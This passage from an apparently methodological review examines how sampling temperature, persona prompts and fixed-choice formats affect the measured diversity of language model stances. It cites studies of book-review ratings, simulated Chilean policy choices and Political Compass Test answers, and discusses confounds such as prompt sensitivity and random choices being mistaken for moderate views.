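The book-review study covered a wider range of temperatures, from 0.7 to 1.5, and compared them with a set of persona prompts. The models also rated each book from one to five stars. A star rating is a graded stance on whether the book is good, so the spread of ratings is the closest thing to a stance score in any of these temperature comparisons.

The table shows the standard deviation of the ratings, which is higher when the ratings vary more. It also shows how many of the aspects raised by human reviewers appeared at least once in the model's reviews. Each cell lists the results for temperature 0.7, temperature 1.5 and personas, in that order.

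| Model | Spread of star ratings | Human aspects covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.57, 0.56, 0.70 | 41%, 52%, 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.98 | 72%, 77%, 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35, 0.47, 0.69 | 64%, 76%, 92% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.73, 0.99, 0.74 | 73%, 84%, 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.41, 0.58, 0.76 | 59%, 74%, 69% |

The ratings of human reviewers had a spread of 1.30. For GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, more than doubling the temperature left the spread of their ratings almost unchanged. For the three open-weight models, it raised the spread considerably, and for OLMo 2 1B it raised it far more than personas did. So whether a higher temperature makes judgements more varied depends on the model.

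GPT 4.1's results also show the difference between content and stance. At the higher temperature, its reviews covered 52% of the human aspects instead of 41%, but its ratings were no more spread out, so the added content apparently came with much the same opinions of the books.

In the table in *Evaluating Pluralism*, both OLMo models covered more aspects at temperature 1.5 than with persona prompts, although the paper's text says that personas consistently beat temperature on coverage. OLMo 2 1B also covered more of the human perspectives at temperature 1.5 (51.6%) than with personas (39.5%).

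Star ratings from Llama 3.1 8B varied more at temperature 1.5 than at the lower temperature, but a classifier of positive and negative tone measured the same average and spread in the reviews at both. This may be because a rating depends on only one or two tokens, so a higher temperature could change four stars to three without changing the rest of the review. If so, the model's answers at a given temperature could look more varied when researchers compare ratings than when they read the reviews.

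The tone scores run from −1 to 1, and the reported averages and spreads imply that nearly every review scored close to −1 or 1. On that assumption, giving GPT 4.1 personas increased negative reviews much more than raising its temperature did. About 96% of its reviews were positive at temperature 0.7, 95% at temperature 1.5 and 83% with personas, compared with about 52% of human reviews.

These figures are imperfect measures of stance. The spreads seem to pool reviews of different books, so they mix differences in book quality with differences of opinion about the same book. The differences between books should stay fairly stable when only the temperature changes, so a rise in the spread probably reflects more variation within each book, but the study doesn't report that variation separately. It also doesn't report whether the reviews at temperature 1.5 were still coherent. A small model might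 give three stars to a book it has just praised, which would raise the spread without adding a real opinion.

The coverage scores can also miss disagreement. The study grouped sentences by their embeddings, and one group contained several sentences that recommended a book and one that questioned why the book was on lists of essential reading.

### Fixed options instead of free text

In some studies the model chooses from fixed options, so researchers don't have to extract a position from text. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models choices between pairs of policy proposals that 1,991 Chilean adults had already made. For each person, they told a model the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then asked it to choose proposal A or B in each of the same 20 pairs. They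 tested nine open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7.

From the choices, they estimated a position for every real and simulated person on a two-dimensional map. In all 27 combinations of model and temperature, the variance among the simulated people was only 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance among the real people. The highest figure came from Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable option, so none of that variance came from random sampling.

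Temperature may still affect stance. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia drew only one choice for each person and pair, so they can't say how often a model would choose differently if asked again. The map also shows differences between people with different profiles, and a very short profile gives a model little basis for distinguishing two people of the same age, sex and politics.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects even at temperature 0. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the positions of the two proposals, between 16.6% and 31.2% of the Chilean choices changed. Adding labels for the ends of the left–right scale changed 28.1% of Qwen3-32B's choices. With the proposals in their original order, the labels also reduced the variance among that model's simulated people from 6.2% to 1.6% of the variance among humans. Researchers who use a slightly different prompt for each sampler could easily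 mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the sampler.

In the main test of *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling, so the study does not compare temperatures or truncation rules.

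Their method would still make such a comparison easy. Suppose a model has a 90% probability of agreeing with compulsory voting and a 10% probability of disagreeing. Top-p at 0.9 would keep only "agree", while min-p at 0.1 would keep both options because its threshold is 9%. A researcher could use the two probabilities to calculate the stance entropy under any sampling rule and temperature, without generating answers or using a stance judge.

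The result might not hold for free text. Debevc and colleagues also had models write an answer first and then pick the option that best matched it, which systematically changed the measured political position. They could compare only 12 exactly matching prompts per model, so the size of the change is uncertain. The effect of samplers could also differ in free text. With fixed options, the sampler acts once on the whole position, but in a written answer it acts at hundreds of steps, any of which could affect the verdict.

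### New stances or more noise

Fixed options also hide incoherence. A model that can no longer answer the question coherently still has to pick one of the options, and its choice counts as a stance. If it picks at random between "agree" and "disagree", its stance entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible score.

Debevc and colleagues found what looks like this problem in a small model. They averaged results over different answer orders and labels, so that a model choosing by position or at random would score at the exact centre of the political map. Their smallest model scored there, as a model that ignored the propositions would. A reader could mistake that score for a moderate view, and someone measuring diversity could mistake it for a wide range of views.

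A high temperature pushes any model in the same direction, because it moves the probabilities of the options closer together. In the voting example, the share of "disagree" rises from 10% at temperature 1 to 25% at temperature 2, and approaches 50% as the temperature rises further. The same happens with propositions that nobody disputes. A model that disagrees that Paris is in France 0.5% of the time at temperature 1 will disagree 6.6% of the time at temperature 2.

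Questions with an obvious answer can serve as a control. If a new stance on compulsory voting appears in 7% of a model's answers at temperature 2, and the model about as often denies that Paris is in France, the new stance may just be an error that the temperature has made more common. In free text, a researcher can also check whether the rest of the answer supports its verdict. A "No" followed by arguments against compulsory voting is better evidence of a second stance than a "No" followed by arguments in favour.
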